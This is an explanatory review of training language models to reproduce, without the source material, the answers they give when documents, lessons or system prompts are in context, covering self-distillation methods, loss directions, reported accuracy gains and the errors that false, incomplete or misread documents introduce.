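# Using a model's own open-book answers as ground truth

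## Open-book answers and why they are used as targets

A language model can answer a question from memory, using only what training has stored in its weights (the numbers that make up the model). It can also answer with useful material in its context (the text it reads before it writes), such as an encyclopedia article, search results, or a worked solution. On many kinds of question, the model is right more often when it has the material, and several methods use this difference for training. They have the model answer with the material, treat that answer as correct without anyone checking it, and train the same model to give the same answer without the material.

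Supplying the source material with every query would be simpler than training a model to answer without it, but *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) identifies three drawbacks. The material takes up room in the context, someone has to design the prompt or search that supplies it, and every query costs more to run. A model that has learned the material avoids these drawbacks.

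### The terms

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) studies how much retrieved text helps models of different sizes. Asked when Australia elected its first prime minister, a model in the study answered 1977 from memory and 1901, the correct year, after retrieving text to read. 1977 is the closed-book answer, which a model gives without extra material, and 1901 is the open-book answer, which the same model gives with it. A target is the answer that training pushes a model towards, or the answer someone marks it against. If training makes the model more likely to answer 1901 without the retrieved text, then 1901 is the target. An external label is a judgement of correctness from outside the model, made by a person, an answer key (such as one that lists 1901), a program or a measurement.

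Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match an external label. Confidence is the probability the model gives to its answer. It can be measured from a figure the model writes out, from the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments it writes), or from how often it repeats the answer over several attempts. By the last measure, a model that writes 1977 in nine attempts out of ten has 90% confidence in 1977. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence.

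### Where the idea comes from

The name "closed-book question answering" comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020). They compared a system that can search a collection of documents to a student in an open-book exam, and a model without documents to a student who had to memorise everything beforehand. OpenBookQA, a set of questions from 2018, had already used "open-book" in the same sense. Roberts and colleagues took T5, a model trained to fill gaps in web text, and trained it further on questions and answers without the documents. Their best version, with about 11 billion parameters, scored 42.8% on WebQuestions, a set of questions from web queries, against 42.4% for the best open-book system in their comparison. On Natural Questions, a similar set, it scored 35.2% against 41.5%. These were different systems,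 so the figures do not show how much any single model gains from a document.

External labels provide an outside check on answers, but they can be wrong. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that automatic marking had rejected and judged only 62% of them to be real mistakes. In the others, the wording differed from the key, the key lacked a valid answer, or the question had no definite answer without a date or a source.

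Their training answers came from existing answer keys. Ryan Greenblatt's short forum post *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI* (2021) describes an early version of a further step, replacing the key with the model's own better-informed judgement. He starts with a simple scheme in which a "judge" copy of a model assesses whether the model's answers are truthful, and the model is trained to give more answers that the judge rates truthful. He then suggests finding relevant passages in a corpus such as Wikipedia and training the judge to give the same verdicts without the passages as it gives with them. This uses open-book targets for the judge's verdicts, but not for the answers themselves.

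Greenblatt doubted that the plain scheme would improve truthfulness much, though he had little confidence in that guess. He thought the model would probably change the style of its answers to make them look more truthful to itself. His doubt applies only partly to the version with passages, since a passage brings in evidence that the judge may lack. The concern about style still applies, because training copies an answer's style along with its content.

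### Three premises

The case for open-book targets rests on three premises, each of which can fail. The extra material must make the answer right more often, the model must be able to learn to give the better answer without the material, and the errors that remain in the open-book answers must do little harm. If all three hold, accuracy rises without external labels.

Let *x* be the question, *C* the extra material and π(*y* | *x*) the probability that the model gives to an answer *y*. Training moves π(*y* | *x*) towards π(*y* | *x*, *C*). This objective includes no term for whether *y* is true, so whether training makes the model more accurate depends on how often *C* leads it to a true answer.

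The material helps more when the model lacks the facts it needs. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested four commercial models on 783 factual questions, with web search off and then with it available. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller models, rose from 41.4% to 74.7% correct. GPT-5 started higher and gained less, rising from 75.5% to 90.7%. The gain can be very small when a model already answers most questions correctly. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), a model got 278 of 300 questions right with no text and 283 with the article of law each question was about. Each question had three options, and a model whose training data included Polish law could rule out the wrong ones from memory. Maths word problems also gain little because, as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* notes, they usually contain all the facts needed to solve them, and retrieved text often distracts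 the model.

Extra material can also make answers worse. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports a model that was about six points more accurate with no context than with clean retrieved passages. The model answered eight questions correctly from memory but incorrectly with the passages. For instance, it named the San Francisco 49ers as the team of the American footballer Colin Kaepernick when it had no context, but wrote "Not enough information" when given passages that didn't address the question. The prompt had told it to answer only from the context, and the runs without context had to use a different prompt, so the instruction may have caused some of the drop. Still, using those answers as targets would train the model to withhold correct answers that it can give from memory. Talaei and colleagues also point out that models can fail to use relevant evidence even when it is in the context.

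If a document improves a model's answers, the improvement may or may not last once the document is removed. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested this with questions about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after their 7-billion-parameter model's training data ended. The model got none of the questions right from memory, but with the correct article in its context it got every detail right on 91% of them. They then used self-distillation, in which the same model acts as a teacher that sees the extra material and a student that learns to match the teacher without seeing it. Afterwards the model scored 89% with no article. Further training on the articles themselves, by ordinary next-word prediction, reached only 9%, which is a good reason to train a model to imitate answers and not just to predict the text of documents. Model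 size also matters, since on science questions a 3-billion-parameter model made so little use of the examples in its context that self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

A model can also learn a fact and then fail to produce it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught the capitals of fictional countries to two copies of a small model, always in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". Both copies could complete that sentence almost perfectly. Given the list entry "- Capital of X:", one copy produced the capital 0% of the time and the other 97.7%. The copies differed only in that the successful one had earlier been trained on other facts in five different forms, including questions and commands. Training four times as long on the new capitals did not improve the 0% result. This was ordinary fine-tuning on small models,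 and the problem should be smaller for a chat model that has already seen many forms of question. But a student model can match its target perfectly in training and still fail to produce the same fact when a user words the request differently.

Some targets are still wrong. The hopeful view is that these are few, and that many repeat mistakes the model makes anyway. Scattered errors may also partly cancel out across many questions, but shared errors, which recur in the same direction across samples, questions or contexts, do not.

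In *GATES*, Stein, Huang and Goldstein (2026) give some evidence of how much wrong targets harm training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths questions that a larger model had written from documents. Judged against an answer key from a larger model, their teacher was right on 70.1% of the training questions with the document and 35.8% without it, so about three in ten of its open-book answers were wrong. A student that learned from all the teacher's attempts still rose from 46% to 54% on held-out questions. Training only on answers that at least half of the teacher's eight attempts shared raised the score to 62%. The test had only 50 questions, so each of these eight-point gains amounts to four questions. They also think the unfiltered attempts did harm by relying on a document the student could not see, so the gap between 54% and 62% does not cleanly measure the effect of wrong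 answers. They warn that agreement among the teacher's attempts may reflect shared errors.

The student copies more than the facts. Shenfeld and colleagues found that students sometimes opened their answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. The student could also copy misplaced confidence. In Kale's test, the average gap between Claude Haiku 4.5's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.14 to 0.26 when search was available, even though it answered far more questions correctly. All four models in the test became overconfident.

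### Outside text and the model's own text

In the strict sense of "open-book", the teacher's context includes text from outside the model, such as an article, search results, or a solution written by a person. The wider sense also covers extra material that the model itself produced, such as several attempts at the same question.

*Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider sense. The model writes easier problems related to a hard one, keeps those it solves consistently, and shows the worked solutions to the teacher with the final answers removed. The student sees only the hard problem. Although none of this material comes from a book or a person, accuracy on maths benchmarks rose by 13.2 and 22.7 points for two sizes of the Qwen3 model answering without extended reasoning.

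Such gains are possible because a model can often produce a correct answer, but not reliably. Before training, the model that Stein and colleagues used produced at least one correct answer in eight attempts on 54.3% of the problems in four maths benchmarks, but its most frequent answer was correct on only 20.2%. Training can narrow this gap by making the correct answers more frequent.

Self-improvement without outside text cannot supply a missing fact, because the model computes everything it writes from its weights, the question and some random draws. The death toll of an earthquake that struck after its training data ended is in none of these. One of its samples might give the right number by luck, but nothing in the model would identify that sample as correct. A model can still work out consequences of what it knows, which is why the method suits mathematics. In *Self-Improvement in Language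 Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) state the general limit that self-improvement cannot create information that is not already in the model. They use the term "sharpening" for what it can do, which is to move probability onto answers the model already prefers, whether or not those answers are correct.

Training on outside text can add new facts to a model, but doesn't guarantee it. Stein and colleagues used outside documents in their experiment, so their method is open-book in the strict sense. After training, the model's most frequent answer was right on 35.4% of the benchmark problems, up from 20.2%, while the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose only from 54.3% to 61.3%. Stein and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement came from making existing abilities more reliable. The disaster questions, where the model went from 0% to 89%, show more clearly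 that new facts entered the weights.

### A worked example with 1,000 questions

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A model answers 1,000 questions twice, once closed-book and once open-book, and both sets of answers are graded against an answer key. Perfect imitation means that after training, the model gives exactly the same answers closed-book that it gave open-book before training.

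| Closed-book answer | Open-book answer | Questions (invented) | Result of perfect imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 370 | Stays right |
| Wrong | Right | 380 | Becomes right |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | Becomes wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | 120 | Stays wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong, different answer | 100 | Stays wrong, with a new answer |

The model initially answers 370 + 30 = 400 questions correctly closed-book, or 40%. It answers 370 + 380 = 750 correctly open-book, or 75%. Perfect imitation of the open-book answers raises closed-book accuracy to the same 75%, with the model gaining 380 right answers and losing 30.

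Training uses 30 + 120 + 100 = 250 wrong targets, but only the 30 spoiled answers lower accuracy. On the 120 questions where both answers make the same mistake, training raises the probability the model gives to an answer that was already wrong. On the other 100, it replaces one wrong answer with another.

Without the answer key, a trainer knows only that the two answers match on 490 questions and differ on 510. In this example, that hardly helps to filter out wrong targets, because the open-book answer is right on 370 of the 490 matches (75.5%) and 380 of the 510 differences (74.5%).

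Real proportions can come close to these. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to search on 681 of Kale's questions. It was right both with and without search on 210 of them, right only with search on 295, right only without search on 33, and wrong both times on 143. Its answers with search would therefore have been wrong targets for 176 questions, or 26%. Kale did not train a model on these answers, and the counts do not show how many of the 143 questions got the same wrong answer both times and how many got a new one with search.

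## Training a model on its own open-book answers

Context distillation trains a model to answer without a piece of context the way it answers with it. Early uses changed a model's style. In 2021, Askell and colleagues trained a model to respond as if its prompt contained fourteen example conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to teaching a model the facts in a set of documents. This version, called prompt distillation, has four steps.

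1. Choose the documents. One of their four collections holds 188 New York Times articles.
2. Have the model write questions about them. It wrote 30 training questions for each of the 1,000 questions in the test, without seeing the test.
3. Have the model answer each training question with the document in its context.
4. Train the model to give the same answers without the document.

In step 4, the trainers add a set of new weights, called a LoRA adapter, to the network and adjust only those. The network serves as the teacher with the adapter switched off and as the student with it switched on. Both receive the question and the answer up to a given token, and the teacher also receives the document. Each assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the adapter until the student's probabilities are close to the teacher's.

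The student is trained to match the teacher's full set of probabilities at each position, so it need not learn every error in the sampled answers. Kujanpää and colleagues sampled the answers in step 3 with a lot of randomness, so some contained garbled passages. If a sampled answer gives a wrong date by chance, the teacher's probabilities at that position should still favour the date in the article, and the student learns that date. But if the teacher misreads the article, its probabilities favour the wrong date and the student learns the mistake.

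Ordinary fine-tuning lacks this protection because it treats every sampled token as the right one. It works better when the answers are sampled less randomly, and with such answers it reached 87.5% on the New York Times questions, compared with 93.6% for prompt distillation.

### The loss

Let *p*(*v*) be the probability that the teacher gives to token *v* at some position in the answer, and *q*(*v*) the probability that the student gives to it. The loss averages a measure of the difference between *p* and *q* over all positions in the answer. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

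- Forward KL: KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]
- Reverse KL: KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*v*) log [*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*)]

Forward and reverse KL divergence are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes the student for assigning too little probability to tokens the teacher is likely to produce. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalizes the student for producing tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, but penalizes it little for leaving something out.

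Suppose a model is asked when Australia elected its first prime minister, counting each year as one token and using invented numbers. The teacher has the right page in its context and assigns 90% probability to 1901, 1% to 1977 and 9% to all other years combined. The student assigns 1% to 1901, 90% to 1977 and 9% to the rest. Both divergences are about 4.0, but they change the student in very different ways.

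The push on a token is the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's score for that token. A negative gradient means that training raises the score. Under forward KL the gradient is *q*(*v*) − *p*(*v*), which for 1901 is 0.01 − 0.90 = −0.89. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) derives the gradient under reverse KL as *q*(*v*) × [log (*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*)) − KL(*q* ‖ *p*)], which for 1901 is 0.01 × (−4.5 − 4.0) = −0.085, about a tenth as strong. If the student had instead given 1901 a one-in-a-million probability, the push would still be about −0.9 under forward KL but only about −0.00002 under reverse KL.

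This is a problem for teaching facts, because the tokens that carry a new fact are the ones to which the student assigns low probability. Kujanpää and colleagues got 92.1% on the New York Times questions with reverse KL and 93.6% with forward KL, all else equal. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method from reverse KL but report that forward KL worked best in practice.

### Teacher-written and student-written answers

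The loss compares the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities at each position in an answer, which either of them can write. In off-policy training, the teacher writes the answer with the document in view. In on-policy training, the student writes it without the document, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token.

In off-policy training, the student practises continuing the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. On-policy training removes this mismatch but creates a different problem when the student lacks the facts. Cho and colleagues give the example of a student that should learn the code ABCD but begins by writing X. The teacher can then only show it how to continue an answer that begins with X, so the student gets no practice at writing B until it has learned to start with A.

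One test used a document that assigned random codes to 64 keys, so no model could know the codes without reading it. A student trained with forward KL on teacher-written answers learned codes of every length tested. When the student wrote the answers instead, recall collapsed for codes longer than a few dozen tokens.

Talaei and colleagues saw a similar effect in ordinary prose. When asked about a fictional company's marketing team, a student begins "Marketing team is" and continues with a generic description. From then on, the teacher's predictions mostly match the generic text, so they provide little correction. On a set of chemistry questions, the gap between teacher and student was 3.3 times as large in the first quarter of a student-written answer as in the last. On questions about recent disasters, off-policy training reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth of the training tokens that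 on-policy training needed, but on-policy training reached a higher final accuracy.

Published results seem to conflict on whether on-policy training works better than training on a fixed set of teacher-written answers. Shenfeld et al. and Talaei et al. find that on-policy training ends with higher accuracy, whereas Cho et al. find that it does worse than every method that uses fixed answers. Most of the conflict probably comes from the direction of the KL divergence. The on-policy method that did badly used reverse KL, and the ones that did well used forward KL.

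Cho and colleagues varied the direction of the loss and the source of the answers separately on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions for which the model may give up to five ranked answers. A correct answer scores 1 in first place, 1/2 in second place, and so on. With reverse KL, the average score was 0.324 on student-written answers and 0.310 on teacher-written ones. With forward KL, the scores were 0.450 and 0.464. Changing the direction of the loss therefore affected the score about ten times as much as changing who wrote the answers.

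Two methods from 2026 let the teacher step in only where it disagrees with the student:

- In adaptive-policy distillation, Cho and colleagues compute a gate *g* = 1 − exp(−κ/τ) at each position, where κ is the forward KL there and τ is a setting. They draw the next token from a mixture that gives weight *g* to the teacher and 1 − *g* to the student, and mix forward and reverse KL in the same proportions. This raised the BioASQ score to 0.486.
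- In speculative self-distillation, Talaei and colleagues let the student write until its probabilities differ from the teacher's by more than a threshold, at which point the teacher writes the next token. The loss is forward KL throughout.

The teacher rarely needs to intervene. In one setting, the gate was more than half open at only 3.8% of tokens before training, and the BioASQ score still reached 0.469. A few names, dates and terms seem to account for most of what a document adds to an answer.

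Trainers also have to decide whether the teacher should change as the student learns. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the student scored 53.9% on a box-pushing puzzle with a frozen teacher and 18.8% with a teacher that changed along with it. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that using the current student as teacher made training unstable, but a frozen teacher gave worse final results than one built from a running average of the student's weights.

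### How close the student gets to the teacher

The table shows the model's accuracy without the material, before and after training, and the untrained model's accuracy with the material. The last column divides the gain from training by the gain from having the material.

| Work and task | Before | After | Untrained model with the material | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kujanpää and colleagues, New York Times articles | 38.2% | 93.6% | 98.1% | 92% |
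| Shenfeld and colleagues, disasters, teacher sees the article | 0% | 75% | 91% | 82% |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, disasters, teacher sees the article and a worked answer | 0% | 89% | 91% (article only) | 98% |
| Cho and colleagues, BioASQ, first answer correct | 12.1% | 46.9% | 73.3% | 57% |
| Ye and colleagues, maths | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.6% | Over 100% |
| Ye and colleagues, Frozen Lake game | 6.3% | 26.5% | 20.2% | Over 100% |

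The New York Times result depended on writing many questions. In a variant where a specialised model wrote the questions, five training questions per test question gave 83.0%, thirty gave 93.7% and two hundred gave 96.8%. More questions cover more of the facts in an article, and the student is unlikely to learn a fact that no training question covers.

Cho and colleagues kept a smaller share of the gain from having the text in context. They trained on one long scientific article at a time for a fixed ten passes, and they note that more computation could change the results. On QASPER, a set of questions about papers on language processing, their method raised the model's score for word overlap with the reference answer from 0.148 to 0.558. Plain on-policy training reached 0.390, and the untrained model with the paper in its context scored 0.764.

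Talaei and colleagues mainly aimed to save computation. Their method was at most 1.4 points less accurate than on-policy training on all three tasks, and it used 38% to 69% fewer training tokens. On the chemistry questions, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 34.2% to 73.5%, while on-policy training reached 71.0%. This task comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who gave their teacher model a solution from the larger model GPT-4o after checking it against the correct answer. The chemistry gains therefore probably depend partly on an answer key, which makes them weaker evidence about training without labels than the gains on documents.

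A larger teacher does not always improve the student. When Kujanpää and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model instead of the 8-billion-parameter one to write the answers and act as the teacher, the student's score fell from 93.6% to 92.3% on the New York Times questions but rose from 79.5% to 82.0% on Reddit posts. They suspect that some of the student's training goes toward copying the larger model's style.

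### Where the worked answers came from

Shenfeld and colleagues reached their headline figure of 89% with a teacher that was given the Wikipedia article about the disaster and a worked answer to the question. GPT-5, a far more capable model than the 7-billion-parameter student, had written both the questions and the answers from the articles. The teacher's probabilities came from the student's own network, but they were conditioned on GPT-5's answers.

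The 75% figure is the better guide to how well training without labels works, because the teacher in that case saw only the article. But GPT-5 still wrote the questions, and a good question already shows which facts are worth learning. The method also needed some labelled questions to choose settings and which version of the trained model to keep.

Prompt distillation also gave the teacher only the document and kept 92% of the gain, so the 14-point gap doesn't mean that a teacher given only the document is always weak. The disaster questions were harder in one respect, because GPT-5 was instructed to write questions that require several pieces of information from the article, and the strict mark requires every detail to be right. With a worked answer, the teacher can see which details to include.

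Cho and colleagues come closer to a label-free design. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote their training questions, but the model being trained wrote all the answers from the document. They removed empty and runaway answers but did not check whether the rest were correct. Unlike Stein and colleagues, they also did not check whether several attempts at an answer agreed.

### Why accuracy can rise

In these experiments, the documents supply facts that the model lacks. The clearest example is the random codes, which existed only in the document. If the student can reproduce them after training without seeing the document, it must have learned them from the teacher, which had access to it.

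Kujanpää and colleagues equate the forward KL between the teacher and a student without the document, averaged over documents, with the mutual information between the document and the next token, given the question and the answer so far. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equality is exact only if the student's probabilities are the average of the teacher's over all the documents the teacher might have read. If the document doesn't change the answer, the loss is zero and the student has nothing to learn. The loss is large when the document changes the answer a lot, even if the document is wrong.

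Students can also use the new facts to answer kinds of questions they were not trained on. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from different paragraphs, but Kujanpää and colleagues trained only on questions about one paragraph at a time. The 8-billion-parameter model's score without the paragraphs still rose from 53.0% to 73.7%. The untrained model scored 79.5% with a search system. Shenfeld and colleagues asked indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025. Their student got 98% of these right, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-5's answers, although its teacher had also seen the worked answers.

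In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the extra material was a set of general lessons instead of a document. The model wrote the lessons from its own solutions to maths problems, without knowing which solutions were correct, and then acted as the teacher with those lessons in its context. One lesson was that remainders often repeat in cycles, which can shorten a long calculation. Lessons like this can remind the model of a method it already knows. The gain was 4.7 points.

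In Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a small grid without falling into holes, the experimenters withheld some of the rules and the model played to work them out. The game's responses gave the model outside information, which helps explain the larger gain.

The wrong kind of extra material lowers the teacher's accuracy, and a student that copied the teacher faithfully would get worse. When Ye and colleagues put the model's raw past solutions in its context instead of the lessons, its accuracy on maths problems dropped from 75.1% to 70.5%.

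Their students were more accurate than the untrained model with the lessons in its context. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the extra practice problems the students saw during training. The way they selected students may also have helped. They saved a version of the student every two steps and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the test itself, which favours lucky versions. In maths, the student's lead over the untrained model with the lessons is 2.1 percentage points, which could shrink on a fresh test.

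### The tests still need labels

All of these papers needed external labels to report an accuracy. Kujanpää and colleagues used answers from an existing reading-comprehension dataset, and a language model marked the student's answers against them. When they checked 1,000 of its marks by hand, 2.2% were clearly wrong, and most of those errors were correct answers marked as wrong. For the disaster questions, GPT-5-mini marked responses against GPT-5's answers. GPT-5.4 wrote about 100 test questions with answers for each article Cho and colleagues used. The maths problems came with numerical answers.

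Except in the maths and the games, these answer keys come from the same documents that the teacher read, so a high score means that the student reproduces what the documents say. If an article gets a death toll wrong, the key contains the same wrong number, and a student that repeats it is marked correct. This may hardly matter for articles about well-documented events. But the 93.6% score measures how faithfully the student learned the New York Times articles, and it measures truth only as far as those articles are accurate.

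Cho and colleagues also used labels before the final test. They chose τ by comparing accuracy on ten articles set aside for this. This is a modest use, since it never changes the teacher's answers, but someone training without any labels would have to guess τ. A poor guess might do little harm, because every value Cho and colleagues tried beat plain on-policy training on BioASQ.

### After training

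A trained model may still get the documents later, for instance when a company runs a search system alongside it. Training could teach the model to ignore them and rely on memory. Kujanpää and colleagues tested this by giving models seven retrieved documents with each question. The trained model scored 96.9% on the New York Times questions, against 96.3% for the untrained one, and 88.5% against 86.3% on Amazon reviews. On Reddit posts it scored 77.8% against 78.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

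So the trained model could still use the documents it was given, and its memory helped a little when the search missed the right one. By comparison, next-word training on the articles hurt the model, which scored 87.1% on the New York Times questions with the same search system. In all of these tests, the search returned documents from the collection the model had learned from. A corrected article would be a harder test, because it would contradict the answer the model had learned.

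Training on documents can also weaken unrelated abilities. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general academic knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 38.3% to 34.0% after prompt distillation and to 31.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing in general instructions, with the original model's responses as the target, brought the score back up to 37.2%.

Estimates of the damage from on-policy training vary. After training on the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.0 point on six general tests. Talaei and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model and measured a loss of 4.5 points, mostly on an instruction-following test. Speculative self-distillation led to a loss of 1.4 points.

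### When the material is a set of instructions

The same training also works with instructions on how the model should behave. Ye and colleagues distilled system prompts, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation. On medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.4% without a system prompt, 72.2% with one, and 76.7% without it after distillation. On spotting unsafe statements, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 30.7% without a prompt, 69.5% with one, and 83.1% after distillation. A smaller model that follows long instructions poorly may still learn the behaviour through training.

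These tasks have right answers, so an external label can show whether the instructions helped. Open Character Training instead trains a model to take on a written character, with a different model as the teacher for part of the process. If the text says that the assistant is patient and dislikes flattery, the answers are meant to fit that description, and no fact about the world makes them correct or incorrect. Success at this shows that a model can absorb a text into its behaviour, but it is not evidence that open-book answers are true.

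## Errors from wrong, incomplete or misread documents

A student that copies its teacher well also copies the teacher's mistakes. An open-book answer can go wrong because the document is false or out of date, because the document lacks the answer and the model fills the gap, or because the model misreads a correct document or adds to it. A false document can also displace a correct answer that the model would have given from memory. (An opinion in the prompt can pull an answer off course too, even when the document is fine.)

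### Faithfulness and truth

An answer is faithful if it follows from the document, and true if it matches the facts. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a passage that wrongly described Justin Fairfax, lieutenant governor of Virginia from 2018 to 2022, as attorney general, and asked which office he had held. The model gave the true answer, "lieutenant governor", under one prompt and the faithful answer, "attorney general", under another.

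Checking an answer against its document measures only whether it is faithful to the document, but a trainer who wants accuracy needs it to be true. The two mostly coincide when the document is correct. Answers that are true but unfaithful seem to be rare when a model has been told to stick to its data. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models explore databases and report what they found, and counted the findings that were true but not derivable from the data. The average was 4.08% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for most models. Such answers would do no harm as training targets, whereas answers that are faithful to a false document are dangerous.

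### The document is false or out of date

In May 2024 a search engine's AI-written answers advised people to add glue to pizza sauce. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, trace the advice to a joke in a forum thread, which the model had reproduced accurately. Outdated documents cause the same kind of error. A model with a 2023 article in its context will probably answer "Rishi Sunak" when asked who the British prime minister is, although he left office in July 2024.

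Lai and Huang measured how often models give a false answer after reading a false document. For each of 3,629 questions about dated news events, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length and style: one supporting the right answer, one asserting a plausible wrong answer, and one leaving the question open. About half the questions concern events after the six tested models' training data ended, and closed-book accuracy on these was between 1.3% and 10.0%. The basic prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and told the model to give the answer it believed. With the false passage, the models still gave the planted answer on 71.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 94.1% (GPT-4.1 Mini) of these later-event questions. This is expected, because a model with no information about an event can only repeat the passage, guess or abstain.

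These rates apply only when a document is false. How often documents are false depends on the collection. Pham Van and Tran cite a finding that 57% of web queries return paragraphs that contradict one another, but this doesn't measure how many of the paragraphs are wrong, and a newspaper archive should be more accurate than the open web. If 2% of documents were false on the point in question and the model repeated 90% of those errors, they would make 1.8% of the targets wrong.

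### The document lacks the answer

Someone asked a retrieval system how much a company called Green Fields Co. had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covered the company's 2018 but did not mention fundraising. The model took the silence to mean that no fundraising had happened, when the right response was that the documents did not settle the question. The case comes from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025). (Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means answering with retrieved text in the context.)

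Models told to abstain when the documents lack the answer often answer anyway. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) instructed 12 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. On 300 of these questions, the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the time, and some also refused up to 29.7% of the questions whose documents did contain the answer. Some of the unsupported answers may have been correct answers recalled from training. But the paper also cites an experiment by Joren and colleagues in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Related but insufficient text seems to make a model answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

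Systems that can search repeatedly do better. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages from a collection and found that its baseline system refused 76.7% of the questions and gave an unsupported wrong answer to 12.8%. A version that searched by explicit keyword rules gave such answers to only 8.3%, probably because a string of failed exact searches is a clearer sign that the evidence is missing than a page of loosely related results. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that an invented claim in an early step can enter the context for later steps, where the model treats it as evidence. The survey also cites error rates of up to 33% for legal research tools that retrieve documents.

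*In RAG We Trust?* reports the opposite extreme, in which a model instructed to answer only from the context abstained in all 147 runs where it was given true but off-topic passages. A trainer can drop abstentions from the training set, which loses some questions, but invented answers are harder to filter out because they look like any other target.

### The document is right and the model misreads it

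Suppose an article reports 120 flood deaths in 2023 and 80 in 2024, and a model asked how many people died in 2024 answers 200. The RAG error collection has real errors of the same type. One model wrongly added two figures from its documents and answered $50 million. Another merged facts about two unrelated defendants. A third embellished its answer with a history of Parkinson's disease that appeared nowhere in its context.

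How often models' document-based output is found to contain unsupported content varies greatly with the test. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. An older leaderboard from the company Vectara, which counts summaries with unsupported content, gives much lower figures. According to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 2.6% there, compared with 6.65% on FaithJudge. For o3-mini at its high setting, the rates were 0.795% and 12.52%, a sixteenfold difference for nominally the same model. The two tests use different texts and different automatic judges, so the rates from either one don't transfer to a new set of documents. Vectara has since introduced a harder benchmark built for complex business documents.

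Small models misread documents more often. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested small reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on questions whose documents contained the evidence. Averaged over five datasets, 66.2% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were faithful to the document, as were 81.3% of answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of another family.

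On questions about news articles, 67.4% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were faithful, but only 39.1% of its responses had no unfaithful sentence among the steps that mattered for the answer. Nie and colleagues then took questions that the model had answered correctly despite a misread step, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about that step. The model got 59.5% of these wrong. They tried five new questions per case and kept the one with the most errors, so the figure is closer to a worst case than an average. In self-distillation, a student that learns to reproduce the teacher's whole response can still be trained on false statements even when the final answer is correct.

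### The document is false and overrides what the model knew

Joe Biden nominated Xavier Becerra as health secretary in December 2020. o4-mini answered this correctly closed-book. It also answered correctly when its context included a false passage naming Julian Castro, as long as the prompt let it prefer its own knowledge. When Lai and Huang changed the prompt to have it check the passage first and then base its answer primarily on it, the model answered Castro.

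The closed-book test separates questions a model could already answer from those it could not. The table gives the share of false passages that led to the planted answer under the basic prompt.

| Model | Older events, closed-book answer right | Older events, closed-book answer wrong or missing | Events after training data ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 53.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 76.4% | 92.0% |
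| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 92.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 74.1% | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% |

Knowing the answer helps protect a model from errors in a document, but for three of the five models tested on older events, this protection failed more often than it worked. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and graded the answers. No person checked the grades, though GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of a sample of 200.

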